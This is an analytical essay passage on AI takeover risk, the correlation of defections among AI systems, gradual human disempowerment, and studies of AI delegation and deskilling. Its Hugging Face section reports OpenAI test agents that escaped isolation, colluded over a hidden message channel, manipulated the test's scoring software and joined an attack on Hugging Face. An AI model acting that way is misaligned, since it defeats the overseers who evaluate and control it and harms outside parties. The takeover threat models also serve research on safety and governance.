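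Scott Alexander worked through several slow-takeoff scenarios for Astral Codex Ten, with help from Kokotajlo. Progress is continuous in all of them, so no single AI system gets far ahead, and people hand much of the economy to millions of AI assistants. In the best scenario, the assistants mostly do what people want. While people still understand what is going on, they ask the assistants for a way to keep later systems safe, and the method works.

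In a worse scenario, the systems turn out to have somewhat different goals but find it useful to keep existing laws and markets. People end up like Native Americans in the modern United States, with little wealth or power but legal protection. Kokotajlo put the chance of something like this working at about 5 per cent.

Alexander's darkest scenario explains why the chance is so low. People can deter AI systems only as long as people could do serious damage in a fight. That ability shrinks as AI takes over the economy and perhaps the armed forces. People might still survive if AI systems with competing goals wanted a general rule protecting weaker groups, in case they later became weak themselves. But the systems might just as easily agree on a rule that leaves people out.

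People may see the danger and still fail to stop. Alexander writes that Native American leaders who were losing a war sometimes invited a European power to help them, and their rivals then had to invite another. He imagines the United States and China bringing in AI systems for the same reason.

These scenarios allow more warnings than a sudden leap in ability would. Alexander considers an amnesty, in which a company or government rewards AI systems that admit to having the wrong goals. The reward raises B, the value of the peaceful option in the inequality above. After an admission, researchers could find out what went wrong in training and recall other copies of the model. Kokotajlo mainly worries that people would break the promise of a reward, and that AI systems would expect them to.

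### How much independence matters

The argument that having many AI systems protects people assumes that when one system turns against people, most of the others do not. Having many owners does not guarantee this, because a bank, a hospital and an army could each buy an AI system that depends on the same model. Alexander expects perhaps three to ten companies to train the largest models, and Kokotajlo suggests that all copies of one model may have similar values.

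Suppose a takeover needs at least six of ten AI systems to defect, and each system has a probability of 0.1 of doing so. If the systems are independent, the probability that at least six defect is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10 − k), summed from k = 6 to k = 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems from ten. The result is about 0.00015, or 1.5 in 10,000. If one shared cause governs all ten, they defect together or not at all, and the probability is 1 in 10. The individual systems are no more dangerous in the second case, but a takeover is almost 700 times as likely.

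The table adds some intermediate cases. It assumes that systems from one maker always defect together and that different makers' systems are independent.

| Where the ten systems come from | Chance that at least six defect |
|---|---|
| Ten makers, one system each | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Five makers, two systems each | 86 in 10,000 |
| Two makers, five systems each | 100 in 10,000 |
| One maker supplies six or more | 1,000 in 10,000 |

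Even a small chance of a shared cause can account for most of the takeover risk. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that ten systems from ten makers are independent, and a 1 per cent chance that a hidden cause would make them all act alike. If the takeover risk is 0.1 when they act alike and 0.00015 when they are independent, the overall risk is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00015, or about 11 in 10,000. This is nearly eight times the risk under full independence.

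Independence also gives people more warning. Among ten independent systems, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one defects, and almost always too few defect to succeed. People can then learn from the failed attempt. If a single shared cause determines whether the systems defect, either all of them do or none do, so good behaviour from all ten could mean that they are safe or that they are all waiting for the same opportunity.

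The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real probability of defection, and one system that runs a power grid could matter more than nine that answer customers' emails. Still, the PHP flaws show both sides of the problem. So many websites use PHP that one flaw exposed millions of servers at once, but differences between those servers made a single attack hard to repeat.

### What happened at Hugging Face

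In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found several models under test had hacked their way out and escaped the company's control. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside account the same day. For that account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote as they reasoned.

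OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents used this channel, sending more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. They divided up the work of fooling the software that scored the test, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

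The agents did not behave independently once they were in contact. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents active on the message channel while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes at least one exception, an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

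Physical or software barriers between AI systems therefore do not make them independent in the sense the calculation requires. These agents had similar training, faced the same scoring system and, in many cases, had the same reason to cheat. Once they could communicate, a discovery by one agent could change what hundreds of others did. One of the investigators, speaking personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

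If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were no more than 3.5 per cent of them. But agents that never found the message channel had no chance to join, so we can't infer that they would have refused. The figures are also uncertain because the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the records missed a small part of the activity.

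Drawing conclusions from this incident about the AI systems that firms and governments use every day is a bigger step. All the agents came from one developer, although they ran on more than one of its models. They were trying to pass a test, some had been given an impossible task, and they did not appear to be trying to take over anything larger. A hospital's scheduling system and a bank's fraud detector from another maker would have different tasks and training, and might have no way to communicate. The incident does not show how often such systems would fail together.

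Knowing what caused the behaviour would help to show how far the lesson extends. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If something peculiar to OpenAI's training produced it, buying from several makers would offer real protection. If it came from rewarding AI systems for completing tasks, which other developers also do, systems from different makers could share the weakness.

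## How useful AI could remove human influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society without a takeover, even if no AI system ever turned against them. In their account, firms, governments and audiences come to prefer AI's work to human work, and institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, stresses that this could happen without AI systems disobeying anyone, misunderstanding their instructions or colluding.

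Gradual disempowerment could happen quickly, despite its name. Zvi cites a suggestion by Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that it might take five to ten years.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve human preferences fairly well at present, but they do not do so automatically.
2. Two things keep them doing so: deliberate human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
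3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one stops serving people, others may follow.
6. If enough of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

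80,000 Hours, in its profile of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, acknowledges that societies wage wars and pollute, but notes that humanity has still grown in number, become richer and lived longer. Zvi thinks institutions often serve people terribly and can keep doing so because modern economies produce such a large surplus. Most of the dispute, though, is about whether institutions that depend less on people will also serve them less well, and whether any resulting loss of human influence would be permanent.

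### Why institutions serve people

People keep institutions aligned with them explicitly, through votes and purchases, and implicitly, because institutions need their work and cooperation. In the imagined town with the automated benefits office, residents exercise explicit control when they vote out a council or appeal against a decision. Before automation, they also had influence that nobody had designed, because the office needed caseworkers who lived in the town, had relatives on benefits and could delay enforcing a cruel rule. An AI system that faithfully applies the same rule removes that influence, even if nobody meant it to.

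Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to underrate because people have never seen what happens without it. Implicit alignment also supports explicit alignment. For example, a government that loses an election leaves office only if officials, police and soldiers accept the result.

Zvi would put more weight on people's ability to rebel. Even dictators have had to keep their subjects able to work and fight, and to worry about what those subjects would do if pushed too far. But he also notes that many regimes treated people very badly while depending on them. Implicit alignment therefore seems to set only a minimum standard of treatment, often a low one. Decent government needs something more, which matters when asking what would survive if rulers no longer depended on their people.

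### The economy

Firms need people as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at about 60 per cent, so most income is payment for people's work. People then influence what firms produce through what they buy.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete for the tasks workers move to. It could also take over decisions about investment, hiring and purchasing. People would then lose their role in directing the economy as well as their wages.

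Each adopter still has a good reason to go ahead. 80,000 Hours describes a financial firm whose AI trading system beats human traders. The firm sees this as a success, and its competitors copy it. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Zvi adds that competition rewards owners who leave their AI systems alone, since having a person approve every step slows the work. An owner could still legally own a business but no longer run it.

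People can lose economic influence while growing richer. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, total wages rise from 60 to 100. Workers as a group can buy two-thirds more, but they are relatively disempowered because their share of the economy has fallen by five-sixths. If money determines what firms build and which political campaigns can afford to advertise, workers have lost most of their influence over both.

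Wages rise as long as output grows by a larger factor than labour's share shrinks. In the example, output grew tenfold and the share shrank sixfold. If output then doubled while the share dropped to 1 per cent, wages would fall sharply.

| Stage | Output | Labour's share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Boom | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Collapse | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |

Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path on which wages rise and then collapse. Correcting course would be hard, because workers would feel best off while they still had some leverage.

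Absolute disempowerment could begin even before wages fell. People need a lot of land, food and energy to live, and AI companies may want the same land and energy for data centres and factories. Suppose workers earned 60 before the boom and spent 30 of it on necessities. If their wages rose to 100 during the boom, but competition from AI companies made those necessities four times as expensive, the necessities would cost 120, more than the workers earned. This example counts only wages, and people who owned shares in AI companies would also receive some of the remaining income. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could end in human extinction partly because people need so many resources.

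### Culture

People have always made, chosen and passed on their own stories, customs and beliefs. Sahoo (2026) explains in *Memetic Capture* that this gives culture a weak safeguard, because a practice that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with their community. If AI systems can keep a practice going, its survival depends less on the health of its human followers.

Sahoo describes three ways AI could displace people from culture. It could produce the stories, songs and images, choose which of them people see and hear, and replace other people as conversation partners. Again, each user gains something. A publisher saves money, a listener hears songs that suit her, and a lonely man gets a companion that is always available. Media companies also gain when content is harder to stop watching, and AI could help them act on this existing bad incentive more effectively.

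Sahoo's case study is Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users tried to bring it out, journalists wrote about it, and their articles probably became training material for later models. Researchers then found they could easily prompt models from other companies to behave similarly. The case suggests that a pattern of behaviour can spread between AI systems through published text. It is much weaker evidence that people are losing control of culture, since human users and journalists did most of the spreading.

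Sahoo considers cultural loss especially dangerous because it is hard to notice. Workers know when they have lost a job, but people whose tastes have slowly changed just want different things. He may be right, but his claim is hard to test for the same reason, since people's satisfaction with their culture no longer counts as evidence against it. A fair test would need measures that don't depend on how people feel. Sahoo proposes some, such as the share of popular works made by people and the share of people's conversations that are with other people.

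### The state

A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks. AI could supply a new source of revenue, watch the population and do much of the administration. Politicians would adopt it to win votes, and a department that used it to process claims in days instead of weeks would have little reason to stop.

In the worked example, the government comes to depend less on workers for its revenue. Suppose it taxes all income at 30 per cent. Before the boom it collects 30, of which 18 comes from wages. Afterwards it collects 300, of which 30 comes from wages. Losing all wage income would have cost it 60 per cent of its revenue before the boom, but only 10 per cent afterwards. These figures understate the change, because a general strike in the old economy would have stopped most profits too.

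Governments have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, and automated forces might not refuse. Zvi expects people to steadily lose the ability to rebel. Ministers could also lose control of public services. 80,000 Hours imagines officials who want to change a public service but don't understand the AI systems behind it well enough to do so.

### How losses spread

People often use one part of society to correct another, such as the state to restrain companies or public opinion to restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this becomes harder when all the parts come under similar pressure. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let them replace more workers, which brings in more money for lobbying.

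A remedy can also shift the burden from one part of society to another. Suppose the government in the worked example responds to workers' falling share by paying them 200 out of the 300 it collects. Workers keep 70 of their wages after tax, so their total income is 270, more than six times the 42 they kept after tax before AI. But about three-quarters of that income now depends on a government decision, and the government hardly needs their taxes. Redistribution has solved poverty by making citizens dependent on the state, so the outcome depends on whether they can still control it.

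The same can happen with culture. If people rely on a social norm of buying from human workers, the norm has to withstand advertising by companies that would profit if it disappeared.

Mutual reinforcement does not have to end in total loss, however. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence in one area, and each point lost causes a further loss of k points elsewhere. If k is below 1, the total loss is

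10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10/(1 − k).

With k = 0.5, people lose 20 points and the process stops. With k = 0.9, they lose 100. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. The lobbying and propaganda examples show that k is probably above zero, but nobody has measured it. Even if k were small, continued improvements in AI could keep causing new losses.

Jedlička criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing only feedback loops that make matters worse, although history has many examples of feedback that slows or reverses a trend. Strikes, boycotts and new political parties could lower k, or even make it negative. His criticism undermines any claim that the trend is bound to continue, but it doesn't show whether resistance would come in time or whether people would still have the leverage to make it work.

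### Would votes and rights be enough?

Pensioners are a counterexample to the claim that institutions look after people because they need them. Most pensioners no longer work, yet democracies give them pensions and medical care. Zvi, who accepts most of the overall argument, also doubts that people are represented because they pay taxes. He recalls Mitt Romney's remarks in the 2012 US presidential campaign about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no federal income tax, and those Americans could still vote.

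One reply is that pensioners live among people the state does need. Workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that abandoned pensioners would anger its workforce. Pensioners therefore show that a person can be secure without being useful, but not that a whole population can, which no society has yet tried.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), makes a broader version of the objection. He observes that, with or without AI, any single person would have almost no bargaining power if the rest of society united against them. Yet societies rarely unite to exploit one law-abiding person, because their members do not collude enough. Cowen expects AI to be decentralised too, with many human owners and many checks and balances, and he sees no real argument that AI systems in China and America would conspire with each other.

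Zvi answers that the argument never assumed a conspiracy. He imagines a world where everyone has a powerful and obedient AI, and competition still forces each person to hand over more decisions to it. Cowen's observation about individuals is harder to dismiss, but it may hold partly because other people want a person's labour or business. A badly treated worker can leave when employers compete for workers, but that competition offers no protection if no employer wants human workers.

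David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that formal rights protect people for long. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These cases show that people can lose power while keeping titles and property. They are weaker evidence of absolute disempowerment, because many aristocrats and most surviving royal families remained very comfortable.

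The power they lost also went to other human beings. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI may lead states to stop caring about citizens whose labour has no economic value, but predicts that power will likewise end up with other people, namely a small number of business executives, officials and owners of capital. It finds little reason to think that the leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies would also lose power if their AI systems were aligned.

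Defenders of the argument can reply that leaders also face competition, and that a leader who keeps overruling a better-informed AI will fall behind. This explains why leaders might stop making most decisions. But they might still be able to give their AI systems new goals, and as long as they could, they would hold a great deal of power. So the case for most people losing influence is considerably stronger than the case for everyone losing it. The difference affects what residents of the town should guard against, even if most of them might not care about it. If the danger is rule by a few people, keeping a human in charge of each AI system offers little protection.

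### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil instead of its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, develops the comparison with the examples of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It says that most of these countries' citizens live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

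The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on free schooling, health care and large numbers of public jobs, so that description is unfair to them. Their citizens are a better example of relative disempowerment, since they have benefits but little power to choose who governs. Kuwait long combined similar benefits with an elected parliament that could obstruct ministers. In 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, but citizens kept their benefits.

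Venezuela had competitive elections for four decades while depending largely on oil. Its democracy then eroded, and in the 2010s its economy collapsed and millions of people left. The country depended on oil throughout, so oil dependence alone cannot explain why Venezuelans fared so much worse in the later period.

Norway, by contrast, was already an established democracy with an effective tax system when companies found large oil reserves there in 1969. It now keeps much of its oil wealth in a public fund and remains democratic. But it still needed its workers, who continued to pay taxes and staff most of the economy. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but weaker evidence that they could survive if the state no longer depended on its citizens economically at all.

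These countries fit a more limited claim than the one in *Position*. Revenue that does not depend on citizens makes it easier for a government to ignore them, but does not force it to. The institutions already in place when the revenue arrives matter a lot. That supports the paper's advice to legislate early, while governments still have reasons to listen.

The comparison with oil states could also understate the danger. Even the richest oil state needs people to drill for oil, protect its rulers and run its ministries, although many of them may be foreigners. A state with sufficiently capable AI might not need them.

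### Work that still needs people

AI may never make people unnecessary. Patients may want human nurses, courts may insist on human judges, and some physical work may remain difficult for robots. If production cannot go ahead without these people, their position could improve as AI spreads.

A standard economic model shows how much depends on this. Let L be the amount of human labour and A the amount of AI work. The ratio of workers' income to the income of AI's owners is then proportional to

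(L/A)^ρ,

where ρ is positive if AI can easily replace people and negative if AI and people need each other. Suppose workers start with 60 per cent of income and the amount of AI work grows tenfold. With ρ = 0.5, workers' share falls to about 32 per cent. With ρ = −0.5, it rises to about 83 per cent. The same increase in AI therefore weakens workers in one case and strengthens them in the other.

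Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the first case holding across most of the economy. That is partly up to companies, which have the most incentive to automate expensive human work. Any leverage workers keep might also be limited to a few occupations. If AI could do everything except maintain power lines, electricians would have a strong bargaining position, but teachers and accountants would benefit only if the electricians used it on their behalf.

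Some jobs may also remain human only because the law requires it. A rule that human judges must decide every criminal sentence protects judges for as long as voters can defend it, so it cannot guarantee that voters keep their power.

### AI advisers that tell the truth

If AI systems serve their users, people could ask them whether they are about to lose control. A loyal AI adviser would warn a minister that a contract was making her department dependent, or tell a shareholder that a new company structure would leave him with no influence. AI representatives could also negotiate for people who lack the time or skill to do so. 80,000 Hours lists a version of this argument among the main reasons to think the problem may solve itself.

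This objection is serious because Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario does not require AI systems to betray anyone. If each system helps its user, the scenario needs an explanation for why so many well-advised people would end up in a future they did not want.

Competition is one reason firms might hand control to AI even when they would all do better keeping people in charge. Suppose two rival firms each gain 3 if both keep people in charge and 2 if both hand control to AI. If only one hands over control, it gains 4 and its rival gains 1. An honest adviser would tell each firm to hand over control, since it gains more that way whatever its rival does. If both follow this good advice, each gains 2 instead of 3.

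The adviser would presumably also suggest an agreement in which both firms kept people in charge. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI makes such agreements easier to reach and enforce. It could help by drafting terms that suit everyone and checking that nobody cheats. But Zvi argues that people who cannot agree to pause AI development will find it even harder to agree on limits to its use, because so many firms, governments and individuals would have to comply.

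People may also fail to ask their AI advisers about the long-term danger, or dislike the answer. A minister who wants to win the next election may tell her adviser to concentrate on that, and a loyal adviser might do so. Developers could build an adviser that kept raising the danger anyway, but they would then be deciding which of her wishes mattered most.

Even so, the objection weakens the argument more than the argument's defenders sometimes admit. Many steps towards disempowerment harm the person who takes them, and people can avoid those steps without needing others to agree. For example, an owner who learns that he is about to lose control of his company can refuse to sign. Advisers would help least where each step benefits the person taking it but harms everyone collectively. Zvi himself thinks that asking an aligned AI to solve gradual disempowerment could work, though he would not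 want it to be the main plan. He worries that people might take irreversible steps before they asked.

### Could people win their influence back?

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of human influence effectively irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for that claim, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Evidence that people have little influence at a given moment meets only the first condition.

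In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that AI-run information systems would draw attention to dramatic short-term crises. Governments would move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and specialists in long-term problems would leave. Once too few remained, officials could no longer challenge AI's decisions, and rebuilding the lost expertise would cost more than institutions were willing to spend. Elections would continue, but values fixed in AI systems decades earlier would shape what governments did.

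Sahoo's simulation assumes that people cannot feasibly recover once their expertise falls below a certain threshold. In the simulation, they cross it in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years with formal ways to challenge decisions and guaranteed attention for important problems. Because the threshold is assumed, these results illustrate how people might cross it but are not evidence that it exists, and the numbers are not forecasts. A single office that has lost all its experienced staff could plausibly get stuck in this way. It is much less certain that a whole country could, because a later government might decide that retraining people was worth the cost.

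It is somewhat encouraging that West Germany and Japan rebuilt democratic institutions after 1945, when many people had little experience of using them. But they had outside help, and their new governments needed their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a worldwide loss of human influence, in which no unaffected country could step in.

People might also lose their last realistic chance to change course long before they suffered the worst effects. Zvi quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who guessed that an irrecoverable loss of control was 1 to 5 years away but extinction was 10 to 20 years away, because robots would take longer to master physical work. If he is right, people could still be living fairly normally after they had permanently lost control.

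### What Christiano and Kasirzadeh add

Besides a sudden breakdown, Christiano's 2019 essay describes a slower scenario, in which AI pursues goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train an AI system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to make people safe, and easier to train one to raise a company's profits than to make its customers better off. At first, improving the measure also improves what people care about. As AI gets better at improving the measure, this stops being true. People revise the measures, but AI finds ways around the revisions, until human reasoning can no longer keep up with systems that have learned to persuade and manipulate.

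In the town, a benefits system meant to reduce complaints might start by paying claims correctly. Later it might reduce them further by making the appeal form harder to find. Its managers could sincerely want to help residents and see only that complaints were falling. Christiano's story therefore explains how an institution can fail people while still trying to serve them, which a loss of human usefulness does not explain. It also gives a fuller account of Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI will follow bad incentives more effectively. Its weakness is that it assumes people will not find other ways to check the results, such as talking to residents who were refused benefits.

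In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many lesser harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people's influence could disappear without those harms or a final shock, even while services kept improving and disasters became rarer.

The two accounts therefore have different warning signs. A decade with few serious AI incidents would be good evidence against Kasirzadeh's scenario but only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. A better test of gradual disempowerment would be how well institutions treated people whose work they no longer needed.

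## What delegation does to human judgement and oversight

If people lose influence over their institutions in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, most of the loss will happen through ordinary delegation. A patient asks a chatbot to explain a test result, a software team lets an AI system write routine code, and a committee asks an AI system for a shortlist of bids. These are just forms of help as long as the people involved could notice a mistake and get the work done another way.

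### Delegation that people can take back

Delegation is revocable if the people who handed over a task could in practice take it back soon enough and without losses they would find unacceptable. It is only nominally revocable if they keep the right to take the task back but lack the knowledge, staff, time or alternatives to do so.

Suppose the benefits office in the imagined town once had 20 caseworkers, who each assessed 50 claims a month, and now has ten because AI does most of the assessing. If the council cancelled the contract, the remaining staff could handle 500 of the 1,000 monthly claims. If new caseworkers took six months to train, 3,000 claims would pile up in that time. With only two caseworkers left, the backlog would reach 5,400, and hardly anyone would be there to train the recruits. The council could legally cancel in either case, but doing so would be much harder with two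 caseworkers left. Each retirement makes cancelling harder, even if nobody decides to make the arrangement permanent.

Staying in control requires different abilities depending on who is delegating. A person must be able to tell whether advice fits the facts and their own values, a team must be able to check work roughly as fast as it arrives, and a committee must be able to consider options beyond those prepared for it.

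Sienicki and Sienicki say that meaningful agency depends on being able to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, not on supervising every action or understanding every component. By that standard, the office with ten caseworkers is much better off than the office with two, even if the staff of both have equally little say over a routine claim.

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview RAND published in June 2026, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse a loss of agency. AI systems that held power would have to choose to give it up, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be costly and complicated. The town could face the last two problems even if its AI systems always followed instructions.

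### The RAND model

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse this kind of loss using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their model is about decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a choice if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member. In a five-person council that decides by majority, any three councillors form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

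AI can change these coalitions by replacing people. Moon and Boudreaux call this human disenfranchisement, using the word more narrowly than Bales does. If AI took over the work of two councillors and the council shrank to three members, two people could settle a vote and only three minimal coalitions would remain.

AI enfranchisement means that AI systems join the group that makes decisions. Suppose the town gave two AI systems a vote alongside its five councillors, making four votes a majority. If the two systems always voted alike, they would need only two councillors to win, while councillors who opposed them would need four of the five. Every councillor would still have a vote, but it would count for less. AI systems can also join a group without having formal votes. If a bank committee never approves a loan without a good score from its AI system, it has effectively given the system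 a veto.

In agenda control, AI influences which options people consider. Counting votes would not reveal this influence, because the same councillors would be voting under the same rules. The influence shows up only if the count includes everyone whose cooperation an option needs to pass, including whoever draws up the list of options.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux treat this state as a marker for how close a group is to irreversible loss. But the coalition's members could all be human, as in a military junta, so its size alone does not show whether people have lost control to AI. The mathematics also cannot show whether any real institution is heading that way. To find out, researchers would have to follow actual committees over time, and they do not yet have an agreed way to do so.

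### How a shortlist can change a vote

Three councillors must decide how to spend a grant. They compare projects two at a time and choose by majority. Their preferences are as follows:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Roads | Library | Clinic | Park |
| Councillor B | Clinic | Library | Park | Roads |
| Councillor C | Park | Library | Roads | Clinic |

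If the councillors consider all four projects, the library wins. It is everyone's second choice, and it beats each of the others by two votes to one.

Now suppose an AI system reads the proposals and shortlists two. In a vote between two projects, the roads would beat the clinic, the clinic would beat the park, and the park would beat the roads. The councillors vote freely, but whoever draws up the shortlist can get any of the four projects chosen. Whenever the library is left out, two of the three councillors would have preferred it to the winner.

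This can happen even if the system has no goal of its own. It might drop the library because its benefits are hard to quantify. A human clerk could do the same, and committees have always depended on the people who prepare their papers. But a council might use one AI system for every shortlist, or many councils might use the same one, and a single bias would then affect all their decisions.

The councillors could protect themselves with a rule that lets any of them add a project to the list. That would work here, because everyone in a small town knows about the library. It would help much less if the system had cut 400 bids down to five, since the councillors would not know which bids it had left out.

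Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. He cares more about the trend than about any single figure. The override rate is hard to interpret because it falls when people stop thinking or when the advice gets better. We would also learn nothing from it about the grant, since the councillors could pick from the shortlist every year without ever rejecting a recommendation. The time available for each decision may be a better guide. If a committee has 40 hours a month and the number of proposals rises from 20 to 200, the time for each falls from two hours to 12 minutes.

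### What people hand over in conversation

The largest study of how individuals delegate to AI is *Who's in Charge?*, by two researchers at Anthropic and two who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars when one has GPS, does not count unless the person needed it to avoid one of these.

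Conversations rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured potential for disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each type of distortion. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a person might have rated some of the "severe" conversations "moderate".

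Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Rates varied greatly by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health or society and less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

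In a typical case of distorted action, someone asked what to write to a partner and apparently sent Claude's words unchanged. Some users came back to say that the message hadn't sounded like them and that they regretted sending it. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent of conversations and had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

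The problem seemed to grow over time. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about cannot fully explain the trend. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have left ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

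Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, since many of them had expressed regret. User ratings may therefore help identify cases where users act against their values, but not cases where they come to believe something false. This could matter for training, although the researchers found that one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies much.

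Anthropic studied its own product and used its own models as judges. The study also looked at conversations one at a time, so it cannot show lasting effects. Someone who sends an apology written by Claude may still be able to write their own. The users who said they could not get through the day without AI are more worrying, because they may be unable to stop relying on it.

### Do people keep their skills?

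*Who's in Charge?* could not test what people can do without AI, but studies of doctors can. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lost skill after using AI. In that study, published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, while the centres were still using AI for other procedures. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones.

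Budzyń and a co-author told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that the size of the fall surprised them, since every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They believed the doctors' behaviour had really changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or there may have been a seasonal effect.

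In a trial in Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
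| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases, so the doctors had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill.

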